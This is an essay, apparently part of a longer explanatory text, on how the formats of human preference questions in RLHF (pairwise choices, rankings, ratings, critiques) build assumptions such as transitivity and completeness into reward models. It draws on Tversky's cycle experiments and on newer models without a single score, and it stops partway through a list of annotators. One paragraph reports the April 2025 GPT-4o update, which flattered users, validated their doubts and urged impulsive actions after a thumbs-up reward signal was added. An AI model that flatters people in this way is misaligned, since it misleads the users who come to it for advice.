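# What the format of a human preference question assumes about human values

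## What a preference question is and how its answers become a reward

A preference question asks a person, called an annotator, to judge one or more responses from an AI model, and the answer is used in training. Companies that build chatbots and coding assistants put these questions to paid workers and ordinary users. A question might ask which of two replies is better, which of four is best, how good a reply is from 1 to 5, or what is wrong with it. A developer uses the answers to train a reward model, which gives any response a single number meant to measure how good it is, and then trains the AI model to write responses that get high numbers. Researchers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

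Developers use human preferences for tasks that have no answer key. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert prints two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, one from Anthropic's Claude and one from OpenAI's ChatGPT, and asks the reader which is better. The reader can't look up the answer, as they could the name of the president of the United States. But most people who read both poems will have a view, including people who could not have written either.

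The format of a question is the kind of answer it permits, and it limits what an annotator can report. Someone who likes the rhythm of one poem and the ending of the other can say so in a written critique but not by clicking on a winner. Leike and colleagues, early proponents of learned reward models, claimed in 2018 that the approach is "agnostic to the ethical paradigm" so long as people supply enough feedback (quoted in Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023, *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*). Whether that is right depends on how much of an ethical view the format of the feedback already contains.

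### From the screen to the trained model

Business Insider's *Inside the Unseen Operation to Turbocharge Claude Code* (2026) describes a typical case. Contractors with software engineering backgrounds compared code from two models and chose the output they preferred, following guidelines from the data company Snorkel. They did not know which model versions they were judging. Each task took about an hour and ended in a choice between A and B, which is one bit of information.

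Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, divide the standard route from such a bit to a trained model into three stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains a language model on examples of good responses. The developer then builds a reward model, usually by giving a copy of a language model a new output layer that produces a single score instead of predicting the next word. The reward model is trained to give the chosen response a higher score than the rejected one. This training usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that one response is chosen over another depends only on the difference between their scores. Finally, in reinforcement learning, the language model generates responses to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely.

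That last stage has a precise goal. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the model as it stood after fine-tuning, and $\pi$ for the model in training. The developer looks for the $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the new model's outputs have moved from the old model's, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The penalty keeps the model from drifting into odd text that happens to score well. The best solution has a simple form:

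$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

So the size of the gap between two scores matters, as well as which score is higher. Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and the old model was equally likely to write either of two responses. At the optimum, the new model is about 2.7 times as likely to write the higher-scoring response as the other if the gap is 1, and about 20 times as likely if the gap is 3.

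Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the AI model directly on chosen and rejected responses. DPO uses the formula above in reverse to infer a reward for each response from the model's own probabilities. It still assumes that each response has one score because, as Raheja and Pochhi point out, it converts pairs into individual scores through the Bradley–Terry model.

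Lambert notes that the chosen response is only better than the alternatives on the screen, so an annotator who picks the less bad of two wrong answers leaves the same record as one who picks the better of two excellent ones. Human answers are also usually only one source of reward. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several things the company tries to reward, including correctness, safety, agreement with its written specification of good behavior, and whether users like the response. The weight given to each affects how the model behaves.

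In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o whose training included a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and the company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting this behavior, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, the case does not isolate the effect of the clicks. But an ordinary engineering decision about which clicks to count, and how much, plausibly helped change how the model treated people who came to it for advice.

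### What annotators see

In a pairwise comparison, the annotator sees two responses and picks the better one. Lambert's *Lecture 8* gives a minimal example, which asks "Which response is better?" and offers "Paris" and a longer sentence about Paris. In Anthropic's early interface for training Claude, the annotator held a conversation with the model and then marked a preference between two possible replies on an eight-point scale, from strongly favoring one to strongly favoring the other. The scale had no midpoint, so annotators could not report a tie. Arena, a public website where visitors compare AI models, does offer a tie button. According to Lambert, Anthropic then reduced its eight points to a binary signal for the reward model.

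A best-of-k choice shows k responses and asks for the best. Image generators use this format. Midjourney, for example, shows several pictures for each request and trains its models on which one the user selects. In early work on language models, Ziegler and colleagues (2019) had people choose from batches of four texts, and later projects moved to pairs. In a ranking, the annotator puts the whole list in order. *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI split each ranking into all the pairs it contains for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. A ranking of four responses becomes six pairwise comparisons.

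A Likert rating is a score for one response on a short ordered scale. In an example from Lambert's lecture, the prompt is "Rate this completion 1-5" and an annotator gives a 4 to a sentence about Paris and the Eiffel Tower. A thumbs-up button works the same way with a two-point scale. Some projects collect ratings of each response on several qualities, then either train a separate reward model for each quality or take a weighted sum of the scores.

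A critique is a written statement of what is good or bad about a response. *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a Stanford textbook, gives an example in its *Conclusion*: "This response is helpful but could be more concise." The survey by Jiang and colleagues includes a dataset in which annotators judged the weaknesses of answers from online question-and-answer forums and suggested improvements. A critique contains no number, so someone has to decide how to use the text. Developers have trained "critic" models to write similar judgments of new responses, which other language models can then act on.

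According to Jiang and colleagues, comparisons come naturally to people but provide little information, while judgments of a single response provide more but are harder to collect. A bare comparison leaves out how strong the preference is and the reason for it.

Pairwise comparison is the dominant format in 2025 and 2026. According to Lambert, almost everyone trains on pairs reduced to "chosen" and "rejected", keeps ratings as supplementary data, and makes little use of critiques. Even ratings are often converted into pairs. A common recipe pairs the highest-rated response to a prompt with a random lower-rated one. For Llama 2, Meta kept some information about preference strength. Annotators marked how strongly they preferred one response, and the reward model had to separate the two scores further when the preference was strong.

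The companies' own documents are consistent with this picture but confirm little of it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 mentions workers who help through "preference selection", and Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data used during reinforcement learning. Google (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* disclose "human-preference data" for Gemini but don't specify its format. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* is more specific, requiring customers who tune a model themselves to supply a prompt and a pair of responses, one preferred and one dispreferred. OpenAI used side-by-side comparisons in 2025 to test models on users before release, but its system card for GPT-5.5 mentions only information that users, trainers and researchers provide or generate. The claim that pairs dominate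 thus rests mostly on the account of a practitioner who has bought and used such data. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of the feedback comes from people and how much from other AI models.

### A borrowed idea of preference

RLHF took its notion of preference from older fields, a history that Lambert and colleagues trace. The *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662 advised readers to weigh a good or an evil together with its probability. Bentham argued that everything in life could be measured on one scale. In 1931 Frank Ramsey quantified preference and belief together. In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a person whose preferences obey a few axioms acts as if maximizing the expected value of a single utility function.

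Engineers developed methods for minimizing a cost, such as the energy a machine uses, where everyone can agree on what success is. Reinforcement learning combined those methods with the idea of reward from the psychology of animal learning. When researchers applied reinforcement learning to language, they used human preferences in place of costs and rewards. Lambert and colleagues argue that the three differ in kind, since a cost is a physical quantity that someone can measure, while a preference belongs to a person, depends on context and changes over time.

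They also separate the *assumptions* that academic theories state openly from the *presumptions* that practitioners adopt without stating them. The claim that any preference can be quantified is an assumption, with centuries of argument behind it. The presumptions include the ideas that pairwise preferences can serve as a basis for human values and that one model can represent many users by aggregating their preferences. The borrowing also omitted doubts that economists had already raised. Amartya Sen distinguished what people choose from what they prefer, and Albert Hirschman stressed that people have preferences about their own preferences (a smoker may want not to want cigarettes).

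In his later lecture, Lambert goes further and says that essentially none of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms hold in RLHF, because preferences drift, depend on framing, can be circular and have many dimensions. This seems hasty. Having many dimensions doesn't violate any axiom, since a person can weigh ten qualities and still rank the options consistently. The other three properties show that people can violate the axioms, but how often annotators do so, and how much it affects the trained model, needs to be tested separately for each assumption.

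### The assumptions, on one small example

Suppose a user asks whether a short story is ready to send to a publisher, and an AI model drafts three replies. Each reply has a score from 1 to 3 on each of three attributes. Higher is better, so the shortest reply gets a 3 for brevity.

| Reply | Accuracy | Kindness | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Y | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Z | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Suppose an annotator prefers whichever reply wins on more attributes. She prefers X to Z because it is more accurate and kinder, Z to Y because it is more accurate and briefer, and Y to X because it is kinder and briefer. Her preferences form a circle, but not because of a slip, since she would answer the same way if shown the same pairs tomorrow.

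The terms that describe what a format takes for granted are these:

- Transitivity means that if a person prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C. Someone who prefers X to Z and Z to Y would have to prefer X to Y, which the annotator above does not.
- Completeness means that for any two options, a person prefers one or is indifferent between them. Shown X and Y, she may answer "X", "Y" or "equally good", but never "I can't compare them".
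- Separability means that a person can judge how good one part or attribute is without knowing the others. A kinder tone would improve an accurate reply and an inaccurate one alike.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) means that the relative odds of choosing A over B do not change when other options join or leave the list. If people pick X twice as often as Y when those are the only two, they still pick X twice as often as Y once Z is there.
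- Ordinal information gives only the order of options, and cardinal information also gives the size of the gaps. "X, then Y, then Z" is ordinal; "X is ahead of Y by twice as much as Y is ahead of Z" is cardinal.
- Interpersonal comparability means that one person's score or gain can be meaningfully set against another's. It holds if Ana's 4 out of 5 expresses the same degree of approval as Ben's 4.

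IIA gets the most attention in the technical literature. *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* makes it a central theme because it greatly simplifies the modeling, but also names differences between people as a key limitation.

If a person's preferences over finitely many options are complete and transitive, each option can be given a score so that preferred options score higher and options the person is indifferent between score the same. Preferences that fail either condition can't be scored this way. This is why a reward model can represent complete and transitive preferences with one number per response. The theorem fixes only the order of the scores, so 3, 2, 1 and 10, 2, 1 describe the same preferences.

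Reinforcement learning treats those two sets of scores differently. With $\beta$ at 1 and equal starting odds, the first makes the top response about 2.7 times as likely as the runner-up, and the second makes it about 3,000 times as likely. The person's order of preference does not determine the gaps between scores. They come from how often annotators choose one response over another in a Bradley–Terry model, or from the steps on the scale when annotators give ratings. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem gives the gaps a meaning, but it requires preferences between gambles ("Z for certain, or a coin flip between X and Y"), which none of the four formats offer annotators.

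### When an assumption is normative

For a researcher who only wants to predict which button people will click, transitivity is a statistical assumption. If it is wrong about a few people, the predictions lose a little accuracy, and a large enough dataset will show how much.

In RLHF, the scores that predict annotators' preferences become the target, and the developer trains a model to produce replies that score highly. Giving each reply a single score now also determines which answers count as error and how conflicts between values are settled. No three numbers can put X above Z, Z above Y, and Y above X, so the developer has to treat part of what the annotator with circular preferences reported as noise. If X gets the highest fitted score, the developer has discarded her preference for Y over X and put accuracy above kindness and brevity, without anyone having argued for that ranking.

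The developer can fairly answer that the AI model must send some reply, that circular preferences leave no reply best, and that a person who wants to act on her values arguably ought to make them consistent. That may well be correct, but it is a claim about how people should value things, which makes the assumption normative. One way to tell a statistical assumption from a normative one is to imagine a careful annotator whose considered answers break it. The assumption is statistical if the developer responds that the forecast will be slightly off, and normative if the developer responds that the annotator is mistaken or that training will proceed as though she had answered differently.

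Disagreement between people raises the same issue. Lambert and colleagues call it an open question whether developers should treat it as noise or as a signal. They report that reward models in studies from 2020 to 2022 agreed with human choices roughly 60 to 75% of the time. Some of the mismatch is carelessness, and some presumably comes from people wanting different things, but a single number per response cannot distinguish the two. Written guidelines, like the ones Snorkel gave its contractors, also define some answers as errors, but people can read and dispute them.

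### The question, the fitted model and the combining rule

An assumption about human values can enter through the question itself, the model that the developer fits to the answers, or the rule for combining different people's answers. Knowing where it entered helps because the remedies differ.

Pairwise questions let the annotator report her circular preferences, one pair at a time. The fitted model then removes the circle, because giving each reply a single score forces the preferences to be transitive. The developer could later fit a different kind of model to the same answers. Raheja and Pochhi describe methods that drop the single score and look instead for a model whose responses no rival model's responses would beat more than half the time. If the developer had asked her to rank the three replies, the data would never have contained the circle, since a ranking has a top and a bottom,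 and no later analysis could recover it.

The question usually introduces the assumption of completeness, when the screen has no button for "equally good" or "I can't say". The rule for combining answers usually introduces the assumption of interpersonal comparability. That rule is often easy to miss, because the developer just pools everyone's answers and fits one reward model to them. Suppose 60 annotators prefer the kind reply Y, 40 prefer the accurate reply X, and each of them is certain. The pooled model gives Y a slightly higher score, exactly as it would for a single person who wavered between the two and picked Y six times in ten. It therefore represents a split between people as a mild preference that none of them holds. Other combining rules exist, but Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1950 shows that no rule based on rankings alone can satisfy a short list of reasonable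 conditions.

The table shows each format in its most common form, where annotators cannot abstain and all their answers are pooled. Ratings of separate attributes have their own row because they rely on separability, which a single overall rating does not.

| Format | Assumed by the question | Assumed by the usual fitted model | Assumed by the usual combining rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | Completeness; without a tie button, also that one response is always better | Transitivity, through one score per response; choice frequencies give the size of the gaps | A split between people means the same as one person's wavering |
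| Best-of-k choice | One response on the list is best | Transitivity and IIA | As for pairwise comparison |
| Likert rating | A person can judge a response on its own; completeness and transitivity, because scores always form an order | Cardinal information: equal steps between points on the scale | Interpersonal comparability: one person's 4 equals another's |
| Ratings of separate attributes | Separability | Attributes trade off at fixed weights and add up | Interpersonal comparability, and the same weights for everyone |
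| Critique | A person can put what matters into words; neither completeness nor transitivity | Depends on how a person or a model turns the text into a score or a revision | No standard rule; whoever merges conflicting critiques decides |

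## Pairwise comparison: one score per response and no cycles

The Bradley–Terry formula determines what happens to the answers of the annotator who prefers X to Z, Z to Y and Y to X.

### The formula and its loss

With $r(x,y)$ again the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that an annotator picks $y$ over a rival $y'$ is

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

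Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A response ahead by 1 wins 73% of the time, and one ahead by 2 wins 88%. Adding 10 to every score doesn't change any prediction, so only the differences between scores matter.

To find the scores, the developer minimizes a loss, which is large when the model's predictions are poor. For a pair in which the annotator chose $y^+$ and rejected $y^-$, the loss is

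$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

and training lowers its average over all pairs. The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the chosen response is ahead by 2, and 2.13 when it is behind by 2. So each click pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down. The pushes balance when the gap matches how often people choose each response. If they pick $y$ over $y'$ 73% of the time, the average loss is lowest at a gap of about 1.

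At least two accounts of how people choose lead to the Bradley–Terry formula. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, start from complete and transitive preferences and assume that a person perceives each response's true score plus a random error. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, the formula follows exactly. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, start from the Luce choice rule, under which a person gives each option a weight and picks it with probability proportional to that weight. If one poem has three times the weight of another, she picks it 75% of the time, and the fitted score is the logarithm of the weight, up to a constant. They simulated 32,768 comparisons by an artificial annotator who obeyed the rule, and their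 reward model closely recovered the hidden weights. They note that whether people obey the rule is an empirical question.

Scoring each response appeals to developers because a hundred responses form 4,950 pairs but need only 100 scores, and those scores can be used to predict the outcomes of comparisons that nobody made. This method assumes that a person's answers about different pairs are consistent with a single score for each response.

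### A test for cycles

The assumption is easiest to check in log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of winning to the chance of losing. A reply that wins 70% of the time has log odds of $\log(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. Under Bradley–Terry, the log odds that one reply beats another equal its score minus the other's score.

Suppose the annotator with circular preferences picks her preferred reply 70% of the time in each pair. Going around the circle, her log odds sum to about 2.54. But for any scores whatsoever, the gaps sum to

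$$(r_X - r_Z) + (r_Z - r_Y) + (r_Y - r_X) = 0$$

No scores can reproduce her answers. Xing (2026) proves in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* that if every pair of responses is connected through some chain of comparisons, scores that reproduce the choice probabilities exist if and only if the log odds sum to zero around every cycle.

The developer can still fit a Bradley–Terry model to these answers. The best-fitting scores make each reply's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. If the developer asks about each pair equally often, every reply wins 70% of the time against one rival and 30% against the other, so all three get the same score and the model predicts 50% for every pair. Its average loss stays at 0.69, while a model that predicted the true probabilities would reach 0.61, and more answers from the same annotator would not help. When the developer then trains the language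 model on these scores, the odds among the three replies stay the same as in the starting model, just as they would if the annotator had no preference among them.

The problem gets worse if the developer asks about X and Z twice as often as about each of the other two pairs. The best fit now puts X first, Y second and Z last, and predicts that X beats Y 54% of the time, even though the annotator still picks Y over X 70% of the time. X comes first because of how often the developer asked about each pair, not because of the annotator's values.

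### What the fit returns when the model is wrong

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, give a condition under which the Bradley–Terry model fits comparison data exactly. It does so if each comparison draws its winner from one pool of responses to the prompt and its loser from another, and neither draw affects the other. A response's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its share of the winners to its share of the losers. A response that makes up 6% of the winners and 2% of the losers gets $\log 3$, or about 1.1. Conversely, for any choice probabilities the model fits, some pair of pools sampled this way would produce them.

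A developer can meet this condition by generating good responses with one model and bad responses with another. The condition fails if someone writes the winning response by editing the losing one, because the two then come as a pair. A good fit is rather weak evidence that human preferences are transitive, because data from a strong generator and a weak one would also fit well even if no person had looked at the responses.

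When the data don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, training returns the set of scores that comes closest. Pukdee and colleagues show that the loss equals a constant plus the average KL divergence between the true choice probabilities and the model's, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. That weighting is why asking more often about X and Z changed the ranking above. To test the result, they trained models on artificial data that fit Bradley–Terry and on data they had altered not to fit. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to about 131,000, the average error in predicted win probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points when the data fit, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 when they didn't. The scores settled down about equally well in both cases, so a developer who watched only the scores would not have noticed the problem.

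Data can fail the test even when the majority choices don't form a circle, as an example from Xing shows. In his model, the log odds of choosing one response over another equal the gap in their considered value (what a person would judge after taking in everything relevant) multiplied by how much attention the person gives that comparison. The model also allows for a default tendency, such as a taste for familiar formats, but the example leaves it out. Let A, B and C have considered values of 2, 1 and 0. Perhaps A and C are long technical answers that are tedious to tell apart, while B is laid out so plainly that C's mistake is obvious beside it. With suitable attention levels, people pick A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60%, and B over C 88%.

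The majority is right in every pair, and the ranking A, B, C agrees with all of them. But if A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 88%, Bradley–Terry requires A to beat C about 92% of the time. A actually beats C less often than that, so the fit compromises by ranking B first and predicting that B beats A 53% of the time. B comes out ahead because its advantage over C is easier to see than A's, which is equally real. So besides transitivity, the model assumes that strengths of preference, as measured by choice frequencies, add up along a chain.

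Xing's more fundamental objection is that a 50–50 split can arise either because the responses are about equally good or because one is much better in a way that people rarely notice. Bradley–Terry treats both cases as a small gap, and comparison answers alone cannot distinguish them. Collecting more answers is also inefficient when attention is low, because halving attention roughly quadruples the number of answers needed to tell which response is better.

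Xing measured the misfit in votes from Chatbot Arena (now called Arena). After he dropped ties and thinly covered pairs, 15,001 votes on 32 AI models remained. The part of the log odds that no set of scores can represent was 4.2% of the total (measured by squared size), compared with the 2.5% that sampling noise alone would produce on average. Noise would rarely produce a share that high (p = 0.008), but the practical loss is tiny, about 0.001 bits per vote after correcting for noise. The votes also pool many people and prompts, which can create cycles that no single voter has. One score per model seems to work well for ranking chatbots on average, but this is little evidence about how a single annotator compares three particular replies.

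### Whether individuals have cyclic preferences

The classic evidence on individuals is Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*. Tversky set out to produce cycles, if he could, and offered people five gambles:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 |

Participants saw each prize as a number but each chance only as a colored sector on a disc. Tversky expected some of them to ignore the small difference in chance between neighboring gambles and take the larger prize, but to notice the large difference between a and e and take the better odds. He screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight who showed signs of this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each student chose between every pair 20 times, with unrelated gambles mixed in to make the repetition hard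 to spot.

One participant picked *a* over *b* 75% of the time, *b* over *c* 85%, *c* over *d* 80% and *d* over *e* 85%. Bradley–Terry scores that matched those four figures would predict *a* over *e* more than 99% of the time, but the participant chose *a* over *e* 15% of the time. For six of the eight participants, the majority choices formed at least one cycle, and Tversky judged the violation of transitivity statistically significant in five.

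Tversky's second experiment was closer to judging text. It used profiles of college applicants with scores for intellect, emotional stability and social skill. He screened 36 students, kept 15, and adjusted the profiles for each one according to how large a difference in intellect that student tended to overlook. About 31% of their triples of choices were circular. He estimated that people with transitive preferences and some inconsistency would have produced 20%. None of the students had noticed that their choices were circular. One student, on seeing the record, said "I must have made a mistake somewhere", but called the rule that predicted the choices reasonable when Tversky explained it.

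Tversky also considered a person who compares two options one attribute at a time, turns each difference into an advantage or disadvantage, and adds these up. He proved that with three or more attributes, such a person is sure to be transitive only if the advantage is strictly proportional to the difference. The annotator who counts how many attributes each reply wins on breaks this condition, since a narrow win counts as much as a wide one. If she instead gave each reply an overall value before comparing, she could not form a cycle. Tversky thought people were more likely to go attribute by attribute when the display encourages it. Putting two replies side by side may do that. If so, the question makes cycles more likely, and the fitted model then removes them.

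#### The case against the cycles

The main challenge came from Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober's *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011). Part of it is statistical. A 1985 reanalysis had already found an error in Tversky's significance test and left only one of his participants with a significant violation of transitivity. The more interesting part is about what a cycle in someone's majority choices means.

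They imagine a professor who meets a student three times a week and always picks whichever of two meeting places is closer to where she is teaching that day. Her order of preference among places A, B and C is ABC on Monday, BCA on Wednesday and CAB on Friday. Over the term, she picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time. This looks like a cycle, but her preferences are transitive at every moment.

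Shifting preferences can explain only so much. Any one transitive order satisfies at most two of the three links in a cycle, so a mixture of transitive orders must obey

$$P(X \succ Z) + P(Z \succ Y) + P(Y \succ X) \le 2$$

If changes of mood or standard fully explain a three-reply cycle, the rate of choosing the preferred reply, averaged over the cycle's pairs, can't exceed two thirds. The annotator who picks her preferred reply 70% of the time in every pair is just over that limit, so such changes cannot fully account for her choices. But with 20 answers per pair, 70% is 14 choices and two thirds is a little over 13, a difference too small for any statistical test to detect. The limit is higher for longer cycles. For five options it is 80%, and the participant whose choices looked flagrant averaged 82%.

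Regenwetter and colleagues tested Tversky's data against mixtures of transitive orders, and only one of his eight participants differed significantly from what such a mixture could produce. They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, updated prizes and two additional sets of gambles. One student differed significantly, in two of the three sets. The test was reasonably powerful on average, rejecting about 77% of 1,000 randomly chosen patterns that no such mixture could produce. Many of those patterns were presumably much further from transitive than a mild cycle would be, so the test may detect mild cycles less often.

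#### Later replies

*Risky decision making* (2016) supports the critics and lists several later studies that failed to reproduce Tversky's pattern. In *Violations of transitive preference*, Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) defend a version of his conclusion. They draw on Bayesian analyses, which measure how strongly the data favor one model over another, whereas a significance test assumes transitivity unless the data reject it. In four replications of the gambling experiment, these analyses found strong evidence against mixtures of transitive orders for about a quarter of participants.

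| Participants | Test | Evidence against transitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Tversky's eight, screened | Majority choices, Tversky's original test | 5 of 8 |
| The same eight | Mixture of transitive orders, significance test (Regenwetter and colleagues) | 1 of 8 |
| The same eight | Mixture of transitive orders, Bayesian (reported by Ranyard and colleagues) | 3 of 8 |
| 18 students, unscreened | Mixture of transitive orders, significance test (Regenwetter and colleagues) | 1 of 18 |
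| Four replications | Mixture of transitive orders, Bayesian (reported by Ranyard and colleagues) | About 1 in 4 |

Allowing for noise and changes of mind, between one person in 18 and one in four seems to have preferences that really are cyclic, on gambles that Tversky designed to produce cycles. None of these experiments used replies from an AI model. Cycles could be less common with those, since nobody chooses the replies to produce them, or more common, since two pieces of writing differ in far more ways than two gambles do.

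Whether a cycle is real makes no difference to the reward model. The professor's log odds sum to about 2.08 around the circle, so a Bradley–Terry fit gives her three meeting places equal scores too. But the remedy depends on whether the cycle is real. If the developer records the day and treats it as part of the prompt, each day has its own consistent scores and the problem disappears. The same approach could work for an annotator who wants brevity when she is coding and warmth when she is asking about her health, but not for someone with a real cycle.

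### Whether cycles are irrational

If cyclic preferences are a mistake, a developer loses nothing of value by removing them. The standard argument that they are a mistake is the money pump, which Tversky called well known in 1969. Suppose a person has X and prefers Y to X, so she pays a cent to swap. She prefers Z to Y and pays another cent. She prefers X to Z and pays a third. She has X again but is three cents poorer, and if her preferences haven't changed, she will make the same trades again.

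One objection is that if she knows all three offers in advance, she can work out that taking Z will lead her back to X. At the second offer, she is therefore choosing between keeping Y and ending up with X. She prefers Y, so she stops there, having paid one cent for something she wanted more than X. Defenders of the argument have designed other sequences of offers to exploit even people who plan ahead like this, but whether those sequences succeed is still disputed.

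Another objection is that even if she would lose money, this doesn't show that anything is wrong with her preferences. She may think the loss is worth accepting if each of her three comparisons is correct. Or she might count choosing X when the alternative is Y and choosing X when the alternative is Z as different options, in which case she never contradicted herself. But distinguishing options this way can excuse any pattern of choices, so she needs an independent reason why the alternative matters.

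Tversky accepted transitivity as a compelling principle but doubted that his participants were irrational. Comparing complex options thoroughly takes effort, and a shortcut that works nearly everywhere may serve a person better than a consistent but more laborious method, unless the situation is designed to exploit the shortcut, as his experiments were. He gave an everyday example of such exploitation, in which a car buyer accepts one accessory after another, each for a seemingly negligible sum, until the price has risen from $2,089 to $2,593 and he likes the car less, at that price, than the plain one he started with.

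Nobody trades with an annotator, so the money pump doesn't affect her directly. It is more of a problem for the developer. With these preferences, if someone picks a reply through a series of pairwise contests, whichever of the three enters last always wins. And a company that releases each new version of a model because annotators prefer it to the previous one could in principle go from Z to X to Y and back to Z, paying for every round of training. These seem to me good reasons to want the final target to be consistent.

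These reasons don't support any particular way of making her preferences consistent. The money pump argument shows at most that she should give up one of her three preferences, not which one. A Bradley–Terry model either gives the three responses equal scores, which erases all three preferences, or ranks them in a way that depends on how often each pair was compared. Tversky cites evidence that people tend to revise their cycles when they see them, which suggests showing the annotator her three answers together and asking which one she would change.

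### Models without a single score

A developer can also keep the cycle by changing the model. The most direct way is to train a model that reads both responses together and outputs the probability that one beats the other. Its answers don't have to be transitive. But comparing every pair among 64 candidate responses takes 2,016 judgments, while a Bradley–Terry model needs 64 scores.

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes and builds on the general preference model, which avoids most of that drawback by giving each response a short list of numbers instead of one. In the simplest version, each response is like a hand on a clock face, and the log odds that one beats another are proportional to the sine of the clockwise angle from the first to the second. If X points to 12 o'clock, Z to 4 and Y to 8, the clockwise angle from each to the next is 120 degrees,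 so X beats Z, Z beats Y and Y beats X, all by the same margin. With a constant of proportionality of about 0.98, the preferred response in each pair wins 70% of the time.

Now add a fourth reply that is better than all three. A hand on the clock beats only the hands in the half circle clockwise from it, and three evenly spaced hands never fit into half a circle. The simple version has no room for a reply that everyone agrees is best. More dimensions help, but Huang and colleagues prove that for any fixed number of them, some cycle leaves no room for a reply that beats all its members. Their remedy is to add an ordinary score back in:

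$$\text{log odds} = \underbrace{r(y) - r(y')}_{\text{transitive part}} + \underbrace{v(y)^{\top} W\, v(y')}_{\text{cyclic part}}$$

Here $v(y)$ is the list of numbers for response $y$, and the matrix $W$ ensures that swapping the two responses flips the sign. The fourth reply gets a high $r$, and the other three still form a cycle.

The measured gains are modest. On RewardBench 2, a test in which a model picks the best of several responses, the combined model built on Google's small Gemma 2B scored 57.6%, against 56.4% for the best general preference model and 55.9% for Bradley–Terry. With Meta's Llama 3.1 8B it scored 71.0%, against 70.1% for Bradley–Terry, but did worse than Bradley–Terry on mathematics. Minor design changes moved the average by similar amounts. Huang and colleagues also found that the part of the model meant to capture cycles may pick up some of the transitive signal.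 The improvement shows that the extra flexibility helps prediction a little, but it doesn't measure how cyclic human preferences are.

Without a single score, the developer also needs a new goal for training, since there is no longer a number to maximize. Nash learning from human feedback, which dates from 2024, treats training as a game between two language models, in which each tries to produce responses that beat the other's. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, the point at which neither side can do better by changing its behavior:

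$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

For the circular annotator, the equilibrium is to send X, Y and Z a third of the time each. Every reply wins exactly half the time against that mixture. The equilibrium doesn't depend on how often the developer asked about each pair, provided the estimated probabilities are accurate.

The approach does better still on Xing's example, where there is no cycle among the majorities. A beats each rival 60% of the time, so the equilibrium is always to send A, which is also the best reply on reflection. Bradley–Terry ranked B first. I think this is a stronger argument for dropping the single score than cycles are, because uneven attention is surely more common than stable circular preferences. But as Xing points out, a more flexible model learns the choices people make, so if inattention leads most of them to pick the worse reply, the equilibrium will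 favor that reply too.

Huang and colleagues also report larger gains from training of this kind. On Arena-Hard, where an AI judges responses to difficult prompts, a language model trained with their combined preference model won 46.8% of the time, against 40.9% with Bradley–Terry preferences. Some of that gain may come from their training schedule rather than the preference model. The schedule emphasizes the transitive part early and brings in the cyclic part gradually.

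The developer mostly loses the ability to say that one reply is better than another in general, because whether a reply is better now depends on what it is compared with. In a cycle there is no best reply to show the user, so two people with the same question may get different answers by chance, and neither the developer nor an outside critic can explain the difference with a score. These models still make some assumptions about preference. If one reply wins 70% of the time, the other must win 30%, which leaves no probability for an annotator who finds the two impossible to compare.

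## Forced answers: ties, incomparable options and people with no settled view

Suppose four annotators compare two of the replies to the user with the short story. X is the most accurate reply, and Y is the kindest. The screen has no tie button, and all four choose X for different reasons.

- One is indifferent. She thinks the replies are equally good and would be content with either.
- One is in conflict. He cares strongly about both accuracy and kindness, feels pulled both ways, and clicks on X to get to the next task.
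- One judges the replies incomparable. She has thought about it at length and concluded that neither is better and that they aren't equally good.
- One has no view. He has never considered what a writer needs to hear before sending off a story, and X was on the left.

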